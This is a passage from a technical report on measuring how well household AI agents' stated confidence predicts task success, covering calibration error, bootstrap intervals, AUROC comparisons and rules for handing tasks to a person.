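ECE also depends on how the estimates are binned, and more so when an agent often gives round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to answer questions and give a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence ratings. For GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice knowledge test, the same answers and confidences gave an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20, but 0.051 with ten bins containing equal numbers of cases.

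These were single questions rather than household tasks, but household agents also round their estimates. When an agent uses only a few values, the simplest solution is to give each value its own bin and merge rare values with their neighbors. Changing the question may also help. When Dai and Wang asked GPT-5.2 for a number from 0 to 20, the difference between the two kinds of bins fell from 0.031 to 0.006.

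A small sample makes ECE too high even for perfect estimates. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier with 200 cases and 15 bins, and the measured error was systematically well above its true value of zero. This happens because ECE takes the absolute size of each bin's gap, so chance differences add up instead of canceling. In a calibrated bin with $n_b$ cases and success rate *p*, the average gap is roughly

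$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi\, n_b}}$$

The table applies this formula to perfectly calibrated estimates spread evenly between 0 and 1, with one estimate per episode.

| Episodes | Bins | ECE to expect by chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 134 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 134 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 1,340 | 10 | 0.03 |

An ECE of 0.09 from one pass through ALFWorld's 134 unseen games is consistent with perfect calibration if the estimates are spread across ten bins. Chance alone produces a smaller ECE when the estimates fall into only two or three bins, because each bin then has more cases.

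Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases produce less bias than bins of equal width, and that the best number of bins grows with sample size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample size, and mentions a proposal to use the cube root of the sample size. Taken literally, that would give five bins for 134 episodes and ten for 1,000.

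A simulation can check whether an agent's expected calibration error (ECE) is higher than chance would explain. The evaluator keeps the agent's estimates, draws a random outcome for each episode with the stated probability of success, and computes ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows which ECE values calibrated estimates would produce by chance. If the agent's real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, its estimates are probably miscalibrated. The simulation requires one episode per game, since repeated attempts at a game tend to succeed or fail together. The Brier score is worth reporting next to ECE because it has no bins and so avoids the bias that binning introduces.

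### Resampling tasks instead of steps

An AUROC or ECE needs a confidence interval, usually computed with the bootstrap. This method draws a new sample from the data with replacement, recomputes the score, repeats this many times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. The interval depends on the unit drawn, because steps in an episode share an outcome and attempts at a task share its difficulty. Drawing individual steps therefore treats a few hundred independent observations as if they were several thousand.

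Hathidara's intervals for the live agent come from drawing whole tasks, with every attempt and step that belongs to them. Other recent agent studies do the same. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each and notes that intervals computed over attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower, which makes the results look more certain than they are. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office-work agents, the correlation between attempts at the same task was 0.48. With *m* attempts per task and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of an average is larger than for independent attempts by a factor of

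$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

For six attempts per task and an intraclass correlation of $\rho$ = 0.48, the design effect is 3.4, so six attempts at one task provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. An evaluator with a fixed number of runs should usually use them to test more tasks.

Drawing individual steps instead of whole runs narrows the bootstrap interval less when episodes are short. On question-answering runs that averaged 3.2 steps, Lin and colleagues got an interval for the calibration error of ±0.027 when they drew steps and ±0.032 when they drew whole runs. They also found that any estimate fitted to the data has to be refitted in each bootstrap sample, which roughly doubled the width of the intervals for those estimates.

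### Four ways to compare successes with failures

AUROC measures how often a success has a higher estimate than a failure. But an agent's estimate may be higher at one step than at another because the task is easier, because the attempt is going better, or because the step comes earlier in the episode, when more of the eventual successes are still running. Hathidara separates these reasons by restricting which steps to compare.

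Let AUC(*A*, *B*) be the AUROC formula from the first section, applied to a set *A* of estimates from successful attempts and a set *B* from failed ones. Let *P* be all the estimates from successes and *N* all those from failures, with subscripts for a task *s* and a step *t*. The four comparisons are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Pooled} &= \text{AUC}(P,\, N) \\
\text{Between tasks} &= \text{AUC}(\bar q(P),\, \bar q(N)) \\
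\text{Within a task} &= \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{s \in M} \text{AUC}(P_s,\, N_s) \\
\text{Within a task, same step} &= \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(s,t) \in C} \text{AUC}(P_{s,t},\, N_{s,t})
\end{aligned}
$$

In the second line, $\bar q$ replaces every estimate with the average estimate for its task, so two attempts at the same task always tie. *M* is the set of tasks with at least one success and one failure, and *C* is the set of task-and-step pairs with at least one of each. The last two comparisons therefore exclude any task that the agent always solves or never solves.

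Consider an agent that attempts two tasks three times each. Its successes take two steps and its failures three.

| Task | Attempts | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Put a mug on the desk | 2 successes | 0.8 | 0.7 | |
| Put a mug on the desk | 1 failure | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Put a hot egg on the table | 1 success | 0.5 | 0.4 | |
| Put a hot egg on the table | 2 failures | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

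This agent's estimate depends only on the task and the step number, so it doesn't reflect whether a particular attempt is going well. Pairing each of the 6 steps from successes with each of the 9 from failures makes 54 pairs. The step from the success has the higher estimate in 40 of them, counting ties as half, so the pooled AUROC is 40/54 = 0.74. The next table shows all four comparisons and the scores for a rule that ignores the agent and ranks every step by how early it comes.

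| Comparison | Agent, all steps | Step counter, all steps | Agent, first two steps | Step counter, first two steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pooled | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Between tasks | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Within a task | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Within a task, same step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Over all steps, the within-task figure of 0.67 reflects only the third step, which failures have and successes lack, rather than an ability to tell good attempts from bad ones. Episode length also affects the between-task figure, because harder tasks have longer episodes, and the step counter scores 0.67 there too. Restricting the comparison to steps that every attempt reaches, or to the same step, lowers the step counter's score to 0.50. In this case, the agent's estimates then show only that it can tell mugs are easier than hot eggs.

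### The untrained agent under the four comparisons

Hathidara scored the untrained 7B agent on 128 held-out ALFWorld tasks at temperature 1.0.

| Comparison | Steps | Agent | Step counter |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pooled | All | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| Pooled | First three | 0.689 | 0.499 |
| Pooled | First | 0.562 | 0.500 |
| Between tasks | First three | 0.825 | about 0.5 |
| Within a task | All | 0.651 | 0.750 |
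| Within a task | First three | 0.606 | about 0.5 |
| Within a task, same step | All | 0.633 | 0.500 |

The agent's estimates have a pooled AUROC of 0.740, lower than the 0.817 obtained by counting steps alone. Nearly every attempt reaches the first three steps, so the step count doesn't help predict success there. The agent's estimates still score 0.689 on those steps, so they contain some information about the outcome early on.

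Most of that information is about the task. The agent never solved 90 of the 128 tasks, always solved 18, and had both successes and failures on the other 20. An agent that can recognize the tasks it never solves will therefore do well in any comparison across tasks. On the 20 mixed tasks, the agent's within-task AUROC in the first three steps was 0.606, with an interval from 0.515 to 0.696. A 14B version of the agent had a similar between-task AUROC, 0.830, but its within-task AUROC was 0.456, no better than chance.

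The between-task AUROC (0.825) is much higher than the pooled one (0.689), although both use the same estimates. This is probably because at temperature 1.0 the agent's estimate varies from one attempt to the next even when nothing else does, and averaging over all the attempts at a task removes much of that variation. An operator watching a single attempt can't average the estimates this way, so the pooled figure for the early steps is closer to what the operator would experience.

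The same-step figure of 0.633, with an interval from 0.565 to 0.715, is the best evidence that the agent notices how an attempt is going. By the tenth step, one attempt may have found the mug while another is still opening drawers, and the agent's estimates are somewhat higher in the attempts that go on to succeed. (Training mainly improved the ranking of tasks and left this ability about where it was.)

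### Attempts that share a history

Repeated rollouts from one state share a history, so they have the same true probability of success. An agent that estimated this probability perfectly would give the same estimate in every rollout. Every comparison between a success and a failure would then be a tie, and the AUROC for these rollouts would be 0.5.

Before the first action, nothing has happened yet to distinguish attempts at the same task, so a within-task AUROC near 0.5 is not a fault in the estimates. The untrained agent scored 0.529 at the first step, and no agent could do much better. If the agent gives its estimate after choosing its first action, that choice is the only real difference between attempts. Suppose half the attempts begin with a good action and succeed 60% of the time, and the other half begin with a bad action and succeed 40% of the time. Even an agent that knew both probabilities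 exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.60.

At temperature 0, the untrained agent's first estimate was 0.50 for tasks of widely different difficulty, so it did not distinguish the easier of these tasks from the harder ones.

For rollouts from the same state, the useful questions are how far the estimate is from the measured success rate and how much it varies when it shouldn't. If the agent gives a different number *q* each time it sees the same history, and the variation is unrelated to the outcome, the expected Brier score is

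$$E\left[(q - Y)^2\right] = \left(E[q] - p\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(q) + p(1-p)$$

If an agent's true success rate from a given state is 0.6, and it estimates 0.4 half the time and 0.8 the other half, it is right on average, but the inconsistency adds 0.04 to its Brier score. Averaging several estimates from the same state would remove most of that.

AUROC makes sense again for a comparison across states, but even exact estimates usually score below 1.0. If the true success rate is 0.8 in half the states and 0.4 in the rest, an agent that gives exactly these numbers has an AUROC of 0.71. An evaluator can estimate this ceiling from the measured success rates and compare the agent's AUROC with it.

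### Calibration at checkpoints along the episode

The step counter is a problem for calibration scores as well as for rankings. Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). The evaluator chooses checkpoints in each episode by a rule that ignores the estimates, such as every step or every fifth step. The evaluator then pairs the agent's estimate at each checkpoint with the episode's final outcome and computes the ECE of all the pairs.

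This pools steps, with the drawbacks described above, and Lin and colleagues say plainly that it is weaker than requiring calibration at every step. An agent that is too cautious early and too confident late can have a low TC-ECE because the errors cancel within a bin. They therefore also report the signed gap at each step *t*:

$$g(t) = \text{mean estimate at step } t \;-\; \text{success rate of the episodes that reach step } t$$

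The tests of the metric covered three tasks and four models, but did not include VirtualHome. In the first task, HotpotQA, an agent searches for passages and answers questions that require more than one of them. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted the same 300 questions, with at most six steps per question. In the second task, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered chains of four unrelated questions. The third task, and the only household one, was ALFWorld, which used the 50-step runs of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described earlier.

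Qwen's HotpotQA results show what pooling can hide.

| Step | Runs that reached it | Mean estimate | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 300 | 0.490 | 0.657 | −0.166 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.634 | 0.659 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.842 | 0.680 | +0.163 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.624 | 0.345 | +0.278 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.559 | 0.276 | +0.283 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.453 | 0.133 | +0.320 |

The agent starts out underconfident and becomes more overconfident the longer it runs. These errors nearly cancel in the average signed gap, which is only about +0.01 over all 954 checkpoints. TC-ECE is 0.125, which shows that the estimates are miscalibrated but not at which steps. An operator most needs a warning in long runs, where the agent becomes most overconfident.

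Finding the step with the worst ECE would not have revealed this. Among steps with at least 30 checkpoints, the highest ECE was 2.3 times the pooled value. But a simulated agent with perfect calibration at every step had a median ratio of 2.2, because steps with few runs have a high ECE by chance. The signed gap is more reliable with small samples because chance errors in opposite directions cancel.

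The same late overconfidence appeared in all four combinations of model and task where the agent gave estimates for the whole run. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates were 0.12 too low over the first ten steps and 0.42 too high over the last ten. Llama's were already 0.30 too high at the start and ended 0.83 too high. A stronger model does not necessarily give better-calibrated estimates. On HotpotQA, Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen, but it was overconfident at every step and had a higher calibration error (a TC-ECE of 0.248, against 0.125 for Qwen).

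The chains of unrelated questions tested the effect of multiplying the confidences in the separate answers. The ECE was between 0.16 and 0.20 for the single answers and between 0.36 and 0.53 for the products.

### Stated confidence against a step counter

Lin and colleagues compared the agents' stated confidence with a forecast based only on the step number, fitted to the outcomes of other episodes. They also corrected the stated confidence with isotonic regression, which replaces each estimate with a success rate learned from other episodes. This rate never decreases as the stated confidence increases.

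| Model and task | Estimate | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Stated | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Stated, corrected | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| | Step number only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Stated | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Stated, corrected | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 |
| | Step number only | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | Stated | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
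| | Stated, corrected | below 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| | Step number only | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, both agents' stated confidence did worse than the step number on every score. On HotpotQA, Qwen's stated confidence ranked the runs slightly better than the step number did but gave slightly worse probabilities, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's stated confidence ranked the runs clearly better than the step number, which had an AUROC of 0.495 because most runs were about the same length. Stated confidence was therefore not consistently better than the step number, and the result depended on how well a run's length predicted its outcome.

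The comparison slightly favors the step forecast because it is based on past outcomes and the agents' stated confidence is not. The corrected rows remove that advantage. The correction fixes calibration almost completely but barely improves ranking.

Llama is the extreme case. After the correction, its TC-ECE is almost zero, the lowest of all the ALFWorld results. But only 11.0% of Llama's checkpoints came from successful episodes, and always estimating 0.110 would give a Brier score of 0.110 × 0.890 = 0.098, the same as the corrected estimates. Llama's original estimates were higher in failures than in successes, so the best rule that never reverses their order was to replace them all with nearly the same number. Anyone who looked only at the calibration error would have chosen estimates that don't help predict which episodes will fail.

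On HotpotQA, the correction also did not remove the late errors. It reduced TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but the signed gap rose from +0.283 to +0.316 at step 5 and from +0.320 to +0.414 at step 6. A correction that uses only the estimate treats a 0.6 the same at step 1 as at step 5.

Llama's AUROC of 0.293 probably understates its ability to predict success. The signed gaps imply that its average estimate rose from about 0.6 in the first ten steps to more than 0.83 in the last ten, while successful episodes finished and left the pool. This alone pushes the pooled AUROC below 0.5, even if the agent can correctly rank two episodes at the same step. The step counter distinguishes step 5 from step 45 well, but it gives every episode at step 20 the same number, so it can't help an operator choose which of them to supervise. A same-step comparison like Hathidara's would show whether the agents'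 estimates help with that choice.

### Acting only on the confident cases

The point of an estimate is to decide what to do, so it is natural to score the decisions. In selective execution, the operator sets a threshold $\tau$ and lets the agent continue only when its estimate *q* is at least that high. Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P(q \ge \tau), \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = P(Y = 0 \mid q \ge \tau)$$

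Coverage is the share of cases left to the agent, and selective risk is the failure rate among those cases. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. If the estimates are useful, the risk falls as the operator leaves fewer cases to the agent. If they are unrelated to the outcome, the curve is flat at the overall failure rate.

The table shows three points on this curve for Hathidara's untrained agents, using the estimates from the first three steps.

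| Coverage | Failure rate, 7B | Failure rate, 14B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 80% | 71% |
| 25%, the most confident | 64% | 43% |
| 10%, the most confident | 51% | 28% |

The 14B agent is more useful here even though it is worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.357 in these steps against 0.277 for the 7B agent. The curve depends only on the order of the estimates, so subtracting 0.3 from all of them would not change it. However, the uncertainty is large. For the 7B agent's most confident tenth, the interval for the failure rate runs from 33% to 68%.

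Keeping a smaller, more confident share of the estimates doesn't always raise the success rate. Over all steps, the 7B agent's success rate was 24.1% for both its most confident tenth and its most confident twentieth. Part of the reason may be that the agent gives round numbers, so many estimates are tied. If more than a tenth of the estimates share the highest value, any further selection among them is arbitrary, and a fair curve would stop at that point.

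An operator who needs a guarantee can add a safety margin. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when a tool-using agent may act without a check, uses the standard bound that, for a threshold chosen in advance, the true risk is at most

$$\text{observed risk} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_\tau}}$$

with probability at least 1 − $\delta$, where $n_\tau$ is the number of independent test cases above the threshold. If 50 episodes are above the threshold and 5 of them fail, the observed risk is 0.10 and the margin for $\delta$ = 0.05 is 0.17, so the operator can only be confident that the true risk is below 0.27. With 1,000 episodes, the margin is 0.04. An operator who tries ten thresholds on the same data and keeps the best one needs a wider margin, about 0.23 for 50 episodes.

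### When to hand the task to a person

The right threshold depends on what a failure and an interruption cost. Suppose a failed chore costs *F*, interrupting a person costs *H*, and the person always finishes the job. Letting the agent continue has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*, so handing over is cheaper when

$$(1-q)\,F > H, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q < 1 - \frac{H}{F}$$

If a failure costs $20 and an interruption $5, the operator should take over whenever the chance of success is below 0.75. Lin and colleagues trace this rule to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer. If the person succeeds only with probability *s*, the threshold becomes *s* − *H*/*F*, where *H* is the cost of an interruption and *F* the cost of a failure. A person who succeeds 95% of the time lowers it to 0.70.

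Unlike the risk–coverage curve, this rule depends on the actual values of the estimates, so calibration matters. In the worked example from the first section, an agent estimated 0.8 in five cases and succeeded in three, and estimated 0.4 in five cases and succeeded in two. With a threshold of 0.75, the operator leaves the first five cases to the agent, whose two failures cost $40, and takes over the other five for $25. Taking over all ten would have cost $50, so the agent's overconfidence at 0.8 made using its estimates $15 more expensive than ignoring them.

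The operator can often do something cheaper than taking over, such as having the agent check its work. *CASEL* compares such options by how much expected harm each one removes and what it costs. Suppose a check costs $1 and halves the chance of failure. The expected costs are then $20(1 − *q*) for continuing, $1 + $10(1 − *q*) for checking and $5 for handing over, and the cheapest choice is

| Chance of success | Cheapest choice |
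|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Let the agent continue |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Have the agent check |
| Below 0.6 | Hand over to a person |

Some failures in a real home also do more harm than others. A cold potato on the countertop is a smaller problem than a microwave left running. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, accounts for this by combining the probability and cost of each class of failure with the expected costs of retries and human review. An agent that gives only one number for success or failure doesn't give enough information for that calculation.

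Lin and colleagues point out that two episodes can have the same risk of failure but differ in how much an intervention would help, which matters when deciding whether to step in. An agent that can't identify which mug the user wants can recover with one answer, but an agent with three steps left and the potato still in the fridge can't finish the task, whatever it is told.

Applying a threshold at every step can also interrupt episodes that are going well, because one low estimate is enough to trigger a handover. Suppose that at each step of such an episode, the agent's estimate has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold for no good reason. If these dips are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 steps is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%. A threshold that looks cautious but reasonable when steps are scored individually would then interrupt most good 30-step episodes.

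An evaluator should therefore test the complete handover rule on whole episodes. This requires recording the agent's runs with handover switched off, so that every episode has an outcome, and then finding the first step at which the rule would have triggered a handover. The evaluator can then count the failures the rule would have caught, the successes it would have interrupted, and the steps the agent would already have used.

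## Comparing seen with unseen scenes and one environment with another

Suppose an agent's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10 on ALFWorld's seen games and 0.18 on the unseen ones. The agent may be worse at judging its chances in new rooms, but the two sets may also differ in base rate of success, mix of task types and episode length. A comparison between ALFWorld and VirtualHome always involves different checks for success, and sometimes different step limits. Any of these differences can change a calibration score even if the agent's ability to judge its chances stays the same.

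The ALFWorld studies that score success estimates don't report results for the same agent on both the seen and unseen test sets, so they can't show whether calibration stays the same in new rooms. Success rates are available for both test sets and both simulators, and they show how much else differs between these settings.

### Unseen tasks are not always harder

In the STeCa study, Wang and colleagues tested prompted and trained agents on all four combinations of simulator and test set. The table shows some of the agents' success rates, in percent. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method, and the "expert runs" agent only imitated successful examples.

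| Agent | VirtualHome, seen | VirtualHome, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 6.3 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 34.2 | 9.4 | 42.9 | 38.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, PPO | 23.9 | 25.0 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, expert runs | 64.9 | 57.7 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, STeCa | 69.6 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 76.1 |

On ALFWorld, Llama-2 agents trained with eight different methods all did better on unseen games than on seen ones. Because the eight agents share a base model and played the same games, their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. Agents built on other base models can do worse on unseen games. Those trained to imitate expert runs scored 67.1% on seen games and 58.2% on unseen ones with Mistral-7B, and 68.6% and 62.7% with Llama-3-8B.

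GPT-4's drop from seen to unseen tasks on VirtualHome is the largest in the table. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the cause, because GPT-4 was only prompted, so both sets should be about equally new to it. The unseen tasks are probably inherently harder, or their target states are harder to match. The STeCa agent, which was trained on the seen tasks, dropped by only 6 points.

### An agent that keeps its old estimate

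Wang and colleagues did not ask for success estimates, but an agent that always gave its seen-set success rate as its estimate would be perfectly calibrated on the seen set. With this approach, GPT-4 would be overconfident by 25 percentage points on unseen VirtualHome tasks.

The table also gives a Brier skill score, which compares the agent with a forecast that always gives the base rate *b* of the set being scored:

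$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{b(1-b)}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, the constant forecast has 0, and anything worse than the constant is negative.

| Agent | Estimate | Unseen success | Estimate minus success | Brier, seen | Brier, unseen | Skill, unseen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, VirtualHome | 0.342 | 0.094 | +0.248 | 0.225 | 0.147 | −0.72 |
| GPT-4, ALFWorld | 0.429 | 0.381 | +0.048 | 0.245 | 0.238 | −0.01 |
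| STeCa, VirtualHome | 0.696 | 0.636 | +0.060 | 0.212 | 0.235 | −0.02 |
| STeCa, ALFWorld | 0.743 | 0.761 | −0.018 | 0.191 | 0.182 | 0.00 |

GPT-4's Brier score on VirtualHome improves from 0.225 to 0.147, even though its estimate goes from exactly right to 25 points too high. Outcomes vary less when success is rare, and here that lowers the score by more than the overconfidence raises it. The skill score corrects for this difference in variance.

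Real agents may behave much like this at the start of an episode, as Hathidara's untrained agent did at temperature 0. An agent's success on seen games is also a poor guide to its success on unseen ones. *EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists two agents built on Qwen2.5-7B that succeeded on 96.0% and 95.2% of seen ALFWorld games, averaged over the six task types. On unseen games, the first fell to 93.1% and the second to 81.8%. If each had used its success rate on seen games as its estimate for unseen ones, the first would have been overconfident by about 3 percentage points and the second by about 13.

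### Adjusting for the mix of tasks

Pick & Place, Cool & Place and Pick Two & Place make up 84 of ALFWorld's 140 seen games but only 62 of the 134 unseen ones. The mix of task types alone would cause the largest change in success rate, a drop from 60% to 46%, for an agent that always succeeded at these three types and always failed at the others, even if it found the unseen rooms no harder.

For most agents, the effect is much smaller. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists success rates for GPT-4o that range from 21.6% on Cool & Place to 75.3% on Pick & Place. If those rates were the same in both sets, GPT-4o would succeed on 49.4% of games with the seen set's mix of task types and 48.3% with the unseen set's mix.

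To remove the effect, an evaluator can standardize by type, which means calculating each type's result separately and then averaging the results with the same weights in both sets. Each type's share of all 274 games is a natural weight. The 7B agent in *ECOS*, by Zhang and colleagues, provides an example. Its success rates are averages over three passes through each set.

| Task type | Seen games | Unseen games | Success, seen | Success, unseen |
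|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick & Place | 35 | 24 | 100.0% | 76.4% |
| Examine in Light | 13 | 18 | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Clean & Place | 27 | 31 | 100.0% | 82.8% |
| Heat & Place | 16 | 23 | 95.8% | 85.5% |
| Cool & Place | 25 | 21 | 81.3% | 92.1% |
| Pick Two & Place | 24 | 17 | 87.5% | 88.2% |
| All, with each set's own mix | 140 | 134 | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| All, with the same mix | | | 93.8% | 85.5% |

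Success falls by 7.7 points before the adjustment and 8.3 after it, so the mix of task types makes little difference for this agent. But the change varied widely by type, with success falling by 24 points on Pick & Place, the simplest chore, and rising by 11 on Cool & Place. An agent that lowered all its estimates by 8 points in new rooms would be right on average but wrong for both of these types.

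The same weights work for calibration. If $\bar q_k$ is the mean estimate for type *k*, $\bar y_k$ is the success rate and $w_k$ is the weight, the adjusted gap is

$$G = \sum_k w_k\,(\bar q_k - \bar y_k)$$

where the weight for Pick & Place, for example, is (35 + 24)/274 = 0.215. For ECE or the Brier score, each episode of type *k* gets the weight $w_k/n_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of episodes of that type in the set being scored.

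Many ALFWorld papers instead report a macro average, which gives every task type equal weight. On the seen set, one failure at Examine in Light lowers this average by 1.3 points, while one at Pick & Place lowers it by 0.5. By this measure, the ECOS agent's result falls by 6.7 points. A macro average is fine for comparing two sets, provided the estimates and the success rates are both averaged this way.

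### Step limits and success checks

The effect of a step limit depends on the agent. The 3B agent in *EVOKE* solved 91.8% of unseen games within 50 actions and 91.0% within 20. A comparison agent trained for as long, but only on each game's original goal, solved 85.9% within 50 and at most 80.6% within 20. Cutting the limit from 50 to 20 would therefore lower the first agent's success rate by about 1 point and the second's by at least 5. If the prompt doesn't mention the limit, the second agent would seem more overconfident under the shorter one.

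The step limit also changes the base rate over pooled steps, because failed episodes run to the limit. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its episodes and takes 10 steps in each success, 50% of all its steps belong to successful episodes when the limit is 30, but only 37.5% do when the limit is 50.

In comparisons between simulators, VirtualHome's final-state check can also make an agent look overconfident by rejecting chores the agent did sensibly. An evaluator should therefore have people review a sample of the VirtualHome failures and count how many were really successes.

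### A fair comparison

Both conditions should use the same model, prompt, temperature, step limit, question wording and treatment of missing answers. The evaluator should take estimates at the same fixed steps and count each episode once at each of those steps.

The most useful result to report first is the signed gap (mean estimate minus success rate) for each condition, since it shows whether the agent overestimates or underestimates its success. The mean estimate and the success rate should also appear separately. If success falls by 10 points on new tasks, a 10-point fall in the mean estimate shows that the agent's estimates reflect the added difficulty, while an unchanged mean estimate shows that they don't.

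The next comparison uses reliability curves, which plot the success rate against the estimate, with one curve for each condition. Suppose an agent always estimates either 0.9 or 0.4, and on both the seen and unseen sets it succeeds in 70% of the games it gives 0.9 and 40% of those it gives 0.4. The two curves are then identical. If the agent gives 0.9 to 80% of the seen games but only 40% of the unseen ones, its ECE is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on the seen set and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 on the unseen set, and the signed gap halves as well. The agent seems better calibrated in new rooms only because it gives 0.9 less often there. An estimate of 0.9 means a 70% chance of success in both sets, so an operator who knows this can use the same threshold for both.

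The skill score shows whether the estimates are more useful than the base rate alone. This is especially important when comparing environments with very different success rates, such as ALFWorld and WebShop in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*.

### How large a difference the games can show

With 140 seen and 134 unseen games and a success rate near 75%, the standard error of the difference in success is

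$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{140} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{134}} \approx 0.052$$

or about 5 points. The difference between two signed gaps is about as uncertain, unless the estimates predict the outcomes well. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 15 points. Detecting a difference of 6 points would take around 800 games in each set.

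By this standard, the STeCa agent's rise of 1.8 points and GPT-4's fall of 4.8 points on ALFWorld could easily be chance. GPT-4's fall of 25 points on VirtualHome is unlikely to be chance, since its standard error is about 3.5 points if the 494 test cases divide evenly between seen and unseen scenes. Dupty and colleagues describe an agent trained with GiGPO as dropping noticeably in new rooms, from 89.1% to 82.8%, but with 128 games in each set, that drop is only about 1.5 standard errors.

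Playing each game several times would help only a little. If attempts at the same game are as correlated as in the ClawsBench pilot, five attempts per game would reduce the standard error from 5.2 points to 4.0, and no number of attempts would bring it below 3.6.

The small number of rooms also makes it harder to draw conclusions about new rooms in general. If the 134 unseen games come from only four rooms, as ALFRED's scene counts suggest, and games in the same room have a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error rises to about 7 points, even if the seen games need no correction for this correlation. Results for each room would show whether one kitchen accounts for most of the difference.

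### Few failures left in ALFWorld

By late 2026, some agents built on small open models solved about 95% of ALFWorld games. The table gives the number of failures implied by the published success rates, averaged over three passes for ECOS.

| Agent | Base model | Step limit | Failures, seen | Failures, unseen |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EVOKE | Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 6 of 140 | 8 of 134 |
| Dupty and colleagues' agent | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50 | 6 of 128 | 7 of 128 |
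| ECOS | Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 9 of 140 | 19 of 134 |
| GiGPO, retrained by Dupty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50 | 14 of 128 | 22 of 128 |

An agent with 8 failures in 134 games can seem well calibrated with almost no self-knowledge. If it always estimated 1.0, its ECE and Brier score would both be only 0.06. Always estimating its overall success rate would give a barely better Brier score of 0.056. Eight failures are also too few to measure precisely how well the estimates rank successes above failures. If the true AUROC is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.1, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

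The remaining failures may also be harder to predict. Dupty and colleagues penalize their agent during training for every step that repeats an observation from the same episode. Its repetitive steps fell to 11.5%, compared with 45.3% for the GiGPO agent. When the GiGPO agent fails, it is mostly repeating itself, while the penalized agent usually keeps exploring until its steps run out. An agent could notice from its history that it is stuck in a loop, but a sensible search that is about to run out of steps looks much like one that is about to succeed.

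A weaker agent gives an evaluator more failures to study. Before its main training, the 3B agent in *EVOKE* solved 60.4% of unseen games, which leaves 53 failures in a single pass. However, the results apply to that agent, and a stronger agent's success estimates may be calibrated differently.

### What VirtualHome studies have measured

STeCa comes close to a calibration test on VirtualHome. Wang and colleagues tried replacing rollouts with GPT-4o scores meant to reflect the chance of success, and with a copy of Llama-2-7B that they trained to predict the rollout success rates directly. They therefore had predicted and measured success rates for the same kind of situation in both simulators.

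However, the predictions were judged only by how well agents trained with them performed. On unseen VirtualHome tasks, those agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with rollout scores, 62.5% with GPT-4o's scores and 61.8% with the trained predictor's. These small differences don't show how far the predictions were from the measured rates, because a predictor that was always 0.2 too high would still rank actions correctly.

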